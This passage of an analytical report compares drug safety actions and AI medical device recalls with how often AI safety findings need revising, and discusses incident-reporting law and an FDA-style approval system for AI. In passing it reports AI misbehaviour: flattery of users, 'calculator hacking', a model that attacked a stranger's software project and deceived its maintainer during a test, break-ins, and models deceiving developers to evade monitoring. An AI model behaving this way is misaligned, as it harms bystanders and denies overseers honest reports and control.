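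The estimate is fragile, though. The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's figures for its own models, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI also tested those models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary use may have been quite different. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they put the probability at 59% that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, 32% that the evidence was too weak to say, and 10% that harm per use had risen.

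### Self-driving cars have a denominator

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report every collision within ten days, and to report each year how many miles their cars drove autonomously. Companies that don't comply face penalties. The state therefore has a count of collisions that doesn't depend on news coverage, and the mileage needed to turn that count into a rate.

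*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check the AI Incident Database. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never had more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did little to raise the correlation.

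Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Even so, anyone following the safety of these cars through news reports would have missed most of what the official record shows, including shifts in 2020, 2021 and 2023 that do not appear in the database.

Dividing by distance also changed the trend, from a flat monthly count in the database to a declining number of incidents per million miles. The decline could easily be chance (p = 0.274), but a flat count while mileage grew rapidly gives no sign that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

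A mile is a convenient unit for crash rates because every mile carries some risk, though a mile in city traffic is riskier than one on an empty road. The risk varies far more between chatbot queries. A billion requests for recipes give a chatbot almost no opportunity to help with a weapon, so the denominator for that harm's rate should include only conversations where it could arise, as Mengesha and colleagues did for self-harm.

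Developers could supply such denominators for the models they run themselves. They can count failures and total use from the same logs, which the FDA cannot do for drugs. OpenAI's published misbehaviour rates come from this kind of count, but few developers publish them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which 14 developers averaged 15% for openness about how people use their models and with what effects, the lowest score of any area.

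For software that people download and run themselves, even the developer has no usage logs. When Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Bookmark counts measure interest in the tools and are weak evidence of how many deepfakes people made.

### What the law makes companies report

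The European Union's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in running power grids. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. The incident must directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

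According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), Article 73 gives companies 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

These duties are new. According to Cooley, the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and those for high-risk systems were due a year later. An amendment then delayed the high-risk obligations. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 12 months for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Even if the duty to report incidents kept its original date, it had applied for only four months by December 2026.

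According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive some of the serious incident reports. That may put more of the reports in one place. But the Act doesn't require anyone to combine all the reports or publish them, as Mengesha and colleagues pointed out before the amendment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to collect data after release but doesn't specify how to analyse it.

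In the United States, the duties come from two states. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", according to Sidhu and colleagues. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

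- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version of the bill set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Neither state requires companies to make their reports public, and Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI as of May 2026.

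The California definition would exclude most of the failures that help show whether pre-release evaluations are reliable. The GPT-4o update that flattered users probably wouldn't qualify. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project during a British test probably wouldn't either, since no one was hurt and the person the model deceived was not its developer. Even with full compliance and publication, reports under these laws would cover the AI equivalent of the worst drug disasters but almost none of the failures comparable to those that lead to boxed warnings.

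### A reporting system designed for AI

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose something broader. They argue that regulators know too little about AI harms to write good rules, and that collecting reports is cheaper and less contentious than licensing models. After reviewing 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, they recommend five features:

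1. A narrow definition of reportable events at first, limited to severe ones, so that trivial reports don't bury the important ones.
2. Regular revision of that definition as new risks appear.
3. Legal protection for companies that report promptly and honestly.
4. Compulsory reporting for the main developers and voluntary reporting for everyone else.
5. Access to the data for other agencies, and to anonymised data for researchers and the public.

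They would use existing channels where possible, so that a failure of AI in a medical device would go to the FDA.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that their system would not produce rates by itself, because estimating the size of a risk from reports also requires knowing how widely people use the model. The system would resemble the FDA's database, which lacks the same denominator. It could still lead to formal corrections, as the FDA's database does, if a regulator or the developers were obliged to act on the problems found through it.

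Developers have good reasons not to report safety failures, since a report can lead to a lawsuit, closer regulation or bad publicity. To address this, Gailmard and colleagues take the Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, and pilots who report their own mistakes get protection from penalties such as losing their licence. Similar protection may not be enough for an AI company, which risks more than a licence. Requiring reports may not be enough either. Bommasani and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, cite evidence of low compliance even where the law requires doctors to report vaccine reactions.

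Their report for California also suggests that developers could be exempted from some mandatory reporting if they test thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but anyone studying how reliable pre-release tests are would lose the results from the companies that test most.

It is also difficult to establish what caused a harm. Many drug reports list several medicines, and the FDA warns that the suspected drug may not have caused the reaction. When someone dies by suicide after sending thousands of messages to a chatbot, investigators must consider the person's illness and circumstances as well as the model, the instructions another company gave it and any safeguards that failed. The European Commission's draft reporting form asks for a likely cause at first and a full explanation in a later report.

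Both the FDA and the OECD monitor have duplicate reports, which are partly a clerical problem. With AI, it is also unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that harms people through many separate deployments of one model, is one incident or many. The answer depends on the purpose, since a measure of total harm should count every person affected, while a base rate for releases needs only one count per model.

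Privacy is a bigger obstacle for AI than for drugs. A useful drug report may need only the patient's age and sex, the medicines and the reaction, and the FDA can publish it without the patient's name. For a chatbot, the main evidence is often the conversation itself, and the conversations that matter most may be about suicide, illness or crime. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced names with codes. A developer could publish only the number of failures and the number of conversations it searched, which is enough to calculate a rate. Outsiders would have to trust both numbers unless an independent auditor could check them against the logs.

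## Is drug approval the right comparison for AI?

An auditor can check a developer's failure counts against its logs only if the developer agrees. The FDA has more power over drug companies, because it can refuse to let them sell a drug if the evidence is inadequate. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, called for a similar approval system for AI in October 2026. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), Hinton told a podcast host that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new medicine, at a cost of roughly a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. Huxiu (2026), another Chinese site, reports that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended.

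Hinton's proposal is about whether governments should regulate AI like drugs. That is a separate question from whether the drug record can predict how well AI safety findings will hold up. A government might want an approval system so that someone other than the developer makes the decision, even if the drug record predicted nothing about AI. The record might also be a good guide to AI models that never needed approval.

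Some differences between drugs and AI matter for only one of the two questions. For example, a foreign laboratory that ignores American law would weaken an American approval system but would not change how often American developers' findings need revision.

### The conditions behind drug approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes the most careful comparison. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter is the Harvard political scientist who found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines. Testing and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than the company's own. A drug company also has reason to stay on good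 terms with the regulator, since much of its future profit depends on drugs still awaiting approval.

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help this system work for drugs. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meets them only in part:

1. **The regulator can identify the product.** A drug is a molecule, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. Developers and customers keep modifying AI models, and it is unclear which modifications create a new product or whether a problem in one version also affects another.
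2. **The regulator can identify the companies.** A drug company has to come forward to get a patent and an approval. The leading AI developers are well known too, but many other companies build products on their models. Those companies can change the risks without having the expertise, or the access to the model, to test for them.
3. **Tests can measure the risks.** Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades. They can estimate how likely it is and what it leads to. Catastrophic risks from AI have no such well-established indicators.
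4. **The regulator can see the tests.** A company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and the trials also involve hospitals and outside scientists. An AI developer can run a test in private and keep no detailed record of it.
5. **The regulator can see the development.** A company can hardly sell a new drug in secret, partly because insurers won't pay for it. A developer could train a model without announcing it, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators might notice.
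6. **The industry and the professions help.** There are few enough drug companies for the FDA to keep track of them, and doctors control most access to their products. AI also has few leading developers at present, but cheaper training could increase the number, and no profession comparable to medicine controls who uses a chatbot.

Models can also be dangerous before release. A drug that fails its trials is usually shelved, and thieves have little reason to take it. But someone could steal an unreleased model's weights or build a similar model, so a review just before release might come too late. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs.

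They think the two most serious obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. They cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an FDA for AI. When American drug regulation began in 1906, the government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it could not stop most of them from going on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Pharmacology and statistics had to develop first. Lighter rules for AI could likewise prepare the way for approval, although Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning gradually is a poor plan if the worst mistakes are hard to recover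 from.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

Some of the proposal's supporters compare AI with medical devices rather than drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compares devices with foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons* says the central proposal is to apply the FDA's principles for high-risk devices to these models.

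One of those principles would be useful even without a full approval system. According to a summary of *Safe before sale*, the FDA approves a test's protocol as well as judging the result. Under such a rule, an AI developer could not pick its tests after learning which ones its model passes. The institute also stresses that risk depends on context. A model's racial stereotypes may come from its training data or weights, but also from who can use it and what they may ask, so no single test is enough.

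The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, convened experts on the FDA and AI and published a memo on their discussion. The memo calls an FDA for AI a "blunt metaphor" and argues that the FDA's approach fits finished applications better than the models they are built on. An evaluator can check whether a program finds tumours on scans, but nobody can list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might do. For such models, the memo suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

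The memo nevertheless describes approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because companies then have the strongest reason to cooperate. Another of its lessons is that the FDA produces knowledge as well as safety. Before the agency existed, much of the drug industry was about as opaque as AI is now. If AI had a similar agency, researchers could eventually use its records to calculate how often AI safety findings need revision, and would rely less on the rate for drugs.

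Opponents of FDA-style approval for AI emphasise the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. By the estimates the paper cites, delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The paper argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for deaths while a useful one awaits approval. It also argues that a delayed AI model could hold back many industries at once, and that large companies could survive the wait more easily than start-ups. It predicts that American courts would see required approval of a text-generating tool as a restraint on free speech.

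The critics compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. This is partly misleading, because most of those years go to discovery and trials, and the FDA's standard review has a deadline of about ten months. Even so, ten months is more than half of a typical model's time on sale, so a review at that pace would be impractical for AI. The critics are also right that a general-purpose model is harder to approve than a pill for one disease. A regulator that approved a model only for summarising documents would have no easy way to stop people from asking it for medical advice.

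The United States has moved towards government testing of AI models, but not towards requiring approval. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering whether companies should have to prove models safe "just like an FDA drug", but the White House chief of staff played this down. An executive order in June 2026 instead created a voluntary process in which companies give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains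 hidden* (2026) came out in September.

Later that month, the vice president repeated that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### What the differences mean for a forecast

Even if an approval system for AI failed for any of these reasons, the drug record could still be informative. But three of the differences might also make a forecast based on it less reliable.

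Some AI harms spread to people who don't use the product. Troglitazone harmed only the people who took it, but the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived during the British test had not chosen to use the model. A weapon built with a model's help could also injure people who had never heard of the model. Carpenter and Ezell call such risks contagious. They note that some biologics also carry a risk of infection, but that specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs.

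This difference affects how bad a failure can be more than how often safety findings need revision. The drug studies count each affected drug once, however severe the harm, so a rate based on them could be roughly right for AI even if the worst AI failures were far more destructive. But the typical damage from a drug is a poor guide to the damage from an AI model. A 5% chance of error may be acceptable for a finding about flattery but far too high for one about biological weapons.

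AI may also fail in ways that nobody has thought to test for. Drug reviewers know where to look for most problems, because many drugs strain the same few organs. AI testers have a much shorter history to draw on. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to American financial regulators before 2008, whose stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

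The known AI cases suggest that this difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Calculator hacking was new, but flattery and the traits behind the Claude models' break-ins were already familiar. Drugs also produce surprises, such as montelukast's psychiatric effects. Still, a list of known failures is weak evidence about unknown ones, because people most easily find what they are already looking for. Forecasts based on past cases will be least reliable for new dangers that come with new abilities.

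Third, a drug needs legal approval before it can be sold, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model. This affects which products are in the post-approval record, because most drugs that enter human testing never reach the market. AI developers hold some models back too. According to Ifeng, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. But nobody publishes a count of such decisions, and no outsider can force a developer to hold a model back.

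AI models get less screening before release than drugs do, so we should expect a larger share of them to have serious undiscovered problems. AI also has no regulator to order corrections, so we should expect developers to formally acknowledge a smaller share of those problems. These effects push the observed rate in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the drug record which is larger. A class of products that reached the market with much less testing than drugs would be a useful check.

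### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices are such a class. Most are programs that help doctors read medical images, though some combine software with a scanner or an implant. Nearly all reached the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, under which a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The pathway doesn't require a new trial in patients. AI developers do something similar when they justify a release partly by comparing the new model with its predecessor. A weakness in the evidence for the older product can then carry over to the newer one.

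Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 (6.3%). Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. A device recall is a milder event than a drug withdrawal, because the maker can often correct the fault without removing the product from the market.

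Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This could be partly because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. But a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which allows for this, also shows that risk was highest in the first year. The estimated share of devices with at least one recall was 3.4% after one year, 6.5% after three and 8.2% after five. For a device not yet recalled, the chance of a first recall was therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that.

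Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted fewer recalls on what must be largely the same list of devices. Their paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled by the end of August 2024. The median delay before a recall was 458 days (about 15 months), which is close to the median service life of an AI model and shorter than the usual delay before a drug safety action.

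Hardware accounts for much of the recall rate. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%), but only 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). A language model has no hardware to fail, so the 2.1% rate is more relevant. It is based on just 14 recalls, though, and many of the programs had not been on sale for long.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes about three-quarters of 113 recalls to software problems. *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* lists software changes among the substantial contributors to recalls, so updates can cause problems as well as original faults. Ren and colleagues also found that devices with a reported problem in how people used them were much more likely to be recalled (12 of 31) than other devices (31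 of 872). Users of general-purpose models have far more opportunities to do something unexpected than users of these devices.

Devices with weaker evidence seem to have had more recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. That gap became much smaller when the researchers adjusted for other device features, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

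A rate of 6.3% may seem low given how little testing most devices had. One reason could be that few people check whether the devices help or harm patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%), and most of these trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome was one such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

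The search relied partly on links in FDA documents and on automated searches of medical papers, so it could have missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues also note that the FDA holds monitoring data it does not publish. But if a program misses one tumour in ten, the errors may go unnoticed unless someone compares its answers with the patients' later outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues mention a widely used hospital warning system that failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Researchers can establish such a failure only by checking many cases.

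Lee and colleagues also could not include software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so their recall counts miss some repairs. A count of AI corrections would likewise miss unannounced fixes.

### Choosing between the reference classes

The table compares drugs with the two groups of devices and with the previous AI model from the same developer, which is a much closer comparison for a new model. The rates describe different events, so they are not directly comparable.

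| Reference class | Measured rate | Similarity to an AI model release | Quality of the data | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 16% had a safety action within five years | Low for the product; higher for the process, in which a small test precedes mass use | Good: a complete list, dated public actions and long follow-up | Slow: the molecule stays the same |
| All AI medical devices | About 8% had a recall within five years | Moderate: AI products with light testing, but narrow tasks and mostly professional users | Fair: a complete list, but short follow-up and few checks on patients | Moderate: important changes generally need another FDA submission |
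| Standalone medical software | 2.1% had a recall by August 2024 | Closer, because there is no hardware to fail | Weak: only 14 recalls, and no rate by time on sale | Moderate, for the same reason |
| The same developer's previous model | 11 of 20 misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | High | Poor for this purpose: one company, and no count of revised safety conclusions | Fast: a successor arrives within months |

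The reference classes most like AI models have the weakest data. For example, the previous model's misbehaviour rates are a reasonable first guess at the next model's, but they can't be used to estimate how often a company has to retract a safety conclusion.

Drugs are the better starting point for that question, even though they are the product least like AI. They have a long record, under a regulator that keeps looking for problems after approval and publishes its decisions. Devices are more useful as a check on timing, because their recalls show that faults in AI products can lead to formal corrections within months. A developer should therefore not assume from the slower pace of drug warnings that its own findings are safe to rely on for several years.

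The 2.1% for standalone software may be low partly because hardly anyone has followed the patients, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a more optimistic forecast for AI models. Drugs go through far more testing than these programs, yet a larger share of drugs later have a safety action. This may be partly because drugs can do more direct damage than most image-reading software, and because the drug studies count public communications as well as stronger measures.

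## What rate does the drug record give for AI, and how should it be adjusted?

The drug studies report how many drugs had a safety action over 5, 10 or 25 years, while a typical AI model is on sale for 16 months. An evaluator using the drug record therefore has to convert its rates to a shorter period. The results are only an illustration, because they assume that safety conclusions about AI models fail at the same pace as those about drugs.

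### From a five-year share to a yearly rate

Of the 396 drugs the FDA approved after its 2007 reform took effect, 14.4% had a safety action within five years. Dividing by five gives 2.9% a year, which is slightly too low because it still counts drugs that have already had their first safety action. The hazard rate corrects for this by measuring the chance per unit of time of a first safety action among drugs that have not yet had one.

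If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance of getting through t years without an event is e^(−ht). Let F be the share of drugs that have had an event by then. It follows that 1 − F = e^(−ht), which rearranges to h = −ln(1 − F)/t. For these 396 drugs, the steps are:

1. The share without a safety action after five years is 1 − 0.144 = 0.856.
2. The natural logarithm of 0.856, with the sign reversed, is 0.155.
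3. Dividing 0.155 by five years gives 0.031, or 3.1% a year.

The table does the same for other groups of drugs.

| Study and drugs | Event | Share affected | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues, approved 1975–1999 | Withdrawal | 4% in 25 years | 0.16% |
| Same drugs | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 20% in 25 years | 0.9% |
| Frank and colleagues, approved after the 1992 law | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 26.7% in 16 years | 1.9% |
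| Doernberg and colleagues, approved after the 2007 reform | Postmarket safety action | 14.4% in 5 years | 3.1% |
| Downing and colleagues, approved 2001–2010 | Postmarket safety action | 30.8% in 10 years | 3.7% |
| Doernberg and colleagues, approved before the 2007 reform | Postmarket safety action | 20.7% in 5 years | 4.6% |
| Mooghali and colleagues, cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Safety action, or a new warning or precaution | 34.6% in 2.2 years | 19% |

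The last share comes from the median time to an action. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 36 had an action, half of them within 2.2 years.

The three rates for postmarket safety actions are close together. Downing and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 25.1% to 37.5% for their ten-year share, which converts to 2.9% to 4.7% a year. Both of Doernberg and colleagues' rates are within that range. The 3.1% rate comes from the most recent approvals, so it is a sensible one to use.

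### The risk changes with time on the market

The hazard rate varies with time since approval. Among the newer drugs with a safety action in their first five years, Doernberg and colleagues found that a quarter had it within 1.3 years, half within 1.8 and three-quarters within 2.5. Those are about 3.6%, 7.2% and 10.8% of all 396 drugs.

Applying the formula to each interval gives a hazard rate of 2.8% a year for the first 1.3 years, 7.6% from 1.3 to 1.8 years, 5.7% from 1.8 to 2.5 years and 1.6% from 2.5 to 5 years. The risk of a first action was highest in the second year. The rate was probably low at first because patients need time to take a drug and be harmed by it, and the FDA needs time to investigate.

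The hazard rate could fall later even if no individual drug becomes safer. Some drugs are much riskier than others, and the riskiest tend to have their first action early. The drugs still without one are then safer on average, which lowers the group's hazard rate.

A constant rate of 3.1% a year happens to give only a small error for a product on sale for about 16 months (1.3 years). It predicts that 4.0% of drugs will have an action by then, compared with the 3.6% implied by the data. By 2.5 years it predicts 7.5%, well below the actual 10.8%. The published figures don't show how the first 14 or so actions were spread over the first 1.3 years, so a forecast for a model's first three months would be mostly guesswork.

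A long-run average can be much more misleading. Half of the withdrawals in Lasser and colleagues' study came within two years, which implies a hazard rate of about 1% a year at first and less than 0.1% afterwards. Applying the 25-year average of 0.16% to a new drug would understate its early risk by a factor of six. AI medical devices were also most likely to be recalled in their first year, which is another reason not to use long-run averages for AI.

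### One model and ten models

At a rate of 3.1% a year, a model on sale for one year has about a 3% chance of an event comparable to a postmarket safety action. The chance that none of ten such models has an event is 0.969¹⁰, or 0.73, so the chance that at least one does is about 27%.

This assumes the models are independent, but models built from the same base and training data often share flaws. They may also go through the same tests. A test suite that doesn't measure flattery, like OpenAI's in April 2025, can miss it in every model.

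At the extreme, if all ten models share every flaw, the chance of at least one event is only 3.1%, but an event would affect all ten. If the ten models belong to three unrelated families, and the models within each family share every flaw, the chance is about 9%. The expected number of affected models is 0.31 in all three cases. Shared flaws make a year with no events more likely, but they increase the number of models affected when an event does occur.

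Drugs are not fully independent either. Like the ACE inhibitors, three blood thinners in Lasser and colleagues' list, approved in 1993, 1994 and 1997, all received the same boxed warning in a single year's *Physicians' Desk Reference*. Their warning was about bleeding around the spinal cord. But related drugs do not always get their warnings together. Timolol received a boxed warning in 1983 that stopping it suddenly could worsen heart disease. Two other beta-blockers received the same warning later, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, and three more had no such warning. Lasser and colleagues recommended reviewing the labels of a whole class when one drug turns out to cause a serious reaction that the others might share.

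### Counting years, versions or use

The 3.1% is a rate per calendar year, which suits drugs because they stay the same. For AI, an evaluator could instead use a rate per product version or per unit of use. This choice can change the estimate more than any difference between the drug studies.

If a developer releases five versions of its main model in a year, about OpenAI's pace in 2026, and the whole series counts as one drug, the chance of an event is 3.1%. This treats each new version as the same product, so evidence about earlier versions still applies to it.

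The other extreme is to treat every release as a new drug with the full five-year risk of 14.4%. The chance that at least one of the five releases has an event would then be 1 − 0.856⁵, or 54%. But a model retired after 16 months won't undergo five years of scrutiny. If each release has only the 3.6% risk that drugs had in their first 1.3 years, the chance falls to 17%.

Counting use is harder, because nobody has established how many chatbot queries are equivalent to a year of treatment with a drug, so an evaluator has to guess. If one year of a model's use provides as many chances to discover a harm as ten years of sales of a typical drug, the exponent is 0.031 × 10 and the chance is 27%. If one year of use is equivalent to a hundred years of sales, the chance is 96%.

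| What the evaluator counts | Assumption | Chance of at least one event in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | All versions together are like one drug | 3.1% |
| Versions | Five releases, each with a drug's risk over 1.3 years | 17% |
| Versions | Five releases, each with a drug's risk over 5 years | 54% |
| Use | One year of use equals 10 drug-years | 27% |
| Use | One year of use equals 100 drug-years | 96% |

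The figures in the two rows for versions are probably too high because they treat the five releases as independent. The last row also extends a five-year rate to a hundred years, even though the hazard rate falls long before that. Extending Lasser and colleagues' lower rate of 0.9% the same way gives 59%, but their study covered only 25 years.

### Do harms appear sooner when more people use a product?

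Few people take drugs for rare diseases (orphan drugs), so we can partly test whether use matters more than time by looking at them. Doernberg and colleagues found a time ratio of 8.29, which means that if an ordinary drug had its first safety action after two years, an otherwise similar orphan drug would have its first after about 16 and a half years. This fits the idea that discovering safety problems depends on use. So does Begosh and colleagues' finding that boxed warnings were more common for drugs with many early prescriptions.

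But an orphan designation is only a stand-in for the number of patients, and it often comes with other features that affect timing. Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, 45 were orphan drugs and 36 were breakthrough therapies, so at least 29 were both. Breakthrough therapies had a time ratio of 0.10. Ratios multiply in this kind of model, so a drug with both designations would have a ratio of 0.83 and get its first action slightly sooner than a drug with neither. Two strong and opposite effects are hard to separate when many drugs have both designations, which may be one reason the estimate for orphan drugs is so imprecise.

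The FDA might also accept a harm from an orphan drug that would lead it to act against an ordinary painkiller, because patients with a rare and severe disease often have no other treatment. This would lower the rate of recorded safety events. However, specialists may watch these patients more closely, which would reveal problems sooner and tend to raise the rate.

The evidence therefore supports the idea that low use delays the discovery of safety problems, but not a conversion factor of eight. It also comes from drugs with unusually few users, and we can infer little from it about products used far more than any drug. In AI, for example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted customers and Fable 5.1 to everyone, so six months without a reported problem would be weaker evidence of safety for Mythos than for Fable.

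### Adding AI's own record

AI also has a short record of its own, and an evaluator can combine the two. One way is to treat the drug rate as if it came from a certain number of earlier AI releases, and then add the real ones. The number of imaginary releases is the weight of the drug record:

estimate = (weight × drug rate + AI events) ÷ (weight + AI releases)

Williams and colleagues studied four ChatGPT releases and knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking. If an evaluator gives the drug rate of 14.4% the weight of ten releases, it counts as 1.44 events in ten. Adding the one event in four ChatGPT releases makes 2.44 events in 14, or 17.4%.

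The table shows how much the result depends on the weight. A weight of 396 counts every drug in the newer group as if it were an AI release, and a weight of zero leaves the drugs out.

| Weight of the drug record | No AI event in four releases | One event | Two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 17.4% | 24.6% |
| 396 | 14.3% | 14.5% | 14.8% |

These figures show how much the estimate depends on the evaluator's choices, and none is a forecast. A safety action is a formal step by a regulator or drug maker, whereas calculator hacking is a fault that OpenAI found in its own product. The drug rate also covers five years, while the four AI releases together cover only August 2025 to March 2026. Replacing 14.4% with 3.6%, the share of drugs with a safety action within 1.3 years, lowers the middle estimate from 17.4% to 9.7%.

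The AI count is just as debatable. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did it too. If we count every release that has the fault, rather than only the one that introduced it, the count is three in four, and the estimate with a weight of ten rises to 32%.

No formula can supply the right weight. A weight of 396 is appropriate only if an AI release is interchangeable with a new drug for this purpose, which nobody has shown. That weight puts the AI rate at 14.4%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. A weight of ten raises the standard deviation to about 11 points, which better reflects how little anyone knows about the AI rate.

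Drug companies face a similar problem when they combine an earlier trial with a new one. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a starting estimate, called a prior, with new data. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the guidance, calls this use of earlier trials "borrowing".

The conditions are strict. According to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company must look for all relevant outside data, including unfavourable studies, and account for differences and bias. It should use methods that reduce the influence of the old data if the new data conflict with them. It should also state the prior's influence as an effective sample size, as the weight of ten does.

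*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) also lists a requirement that companies work out in advance how their method would perform. An evaluator can do this for AI by supposing that the rate from the drug record is far too low. If half of all AI releases had a serious problem, four releases would produce two events on average. With a weight of ten on the drug record, the estimate would then be 24.6%, about half the true rate, and after 40 releases it would reach 43%. With a weight of 396, it would be only 18% after 40 releases, so the drug data would hide the problem for years.

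Four releases are too few to reveal such an error. The chance of exactly one event in four is 36% if the true rate is 14.4%, and still 25% if it is 50%. If the drug record counts as ten releases, AI's own record would start to outweigh it after ten releases. At OpenAI's recent pace, six more would take about a year, provided somebody followed each of them in the same way.

### Who chooses the reference class?

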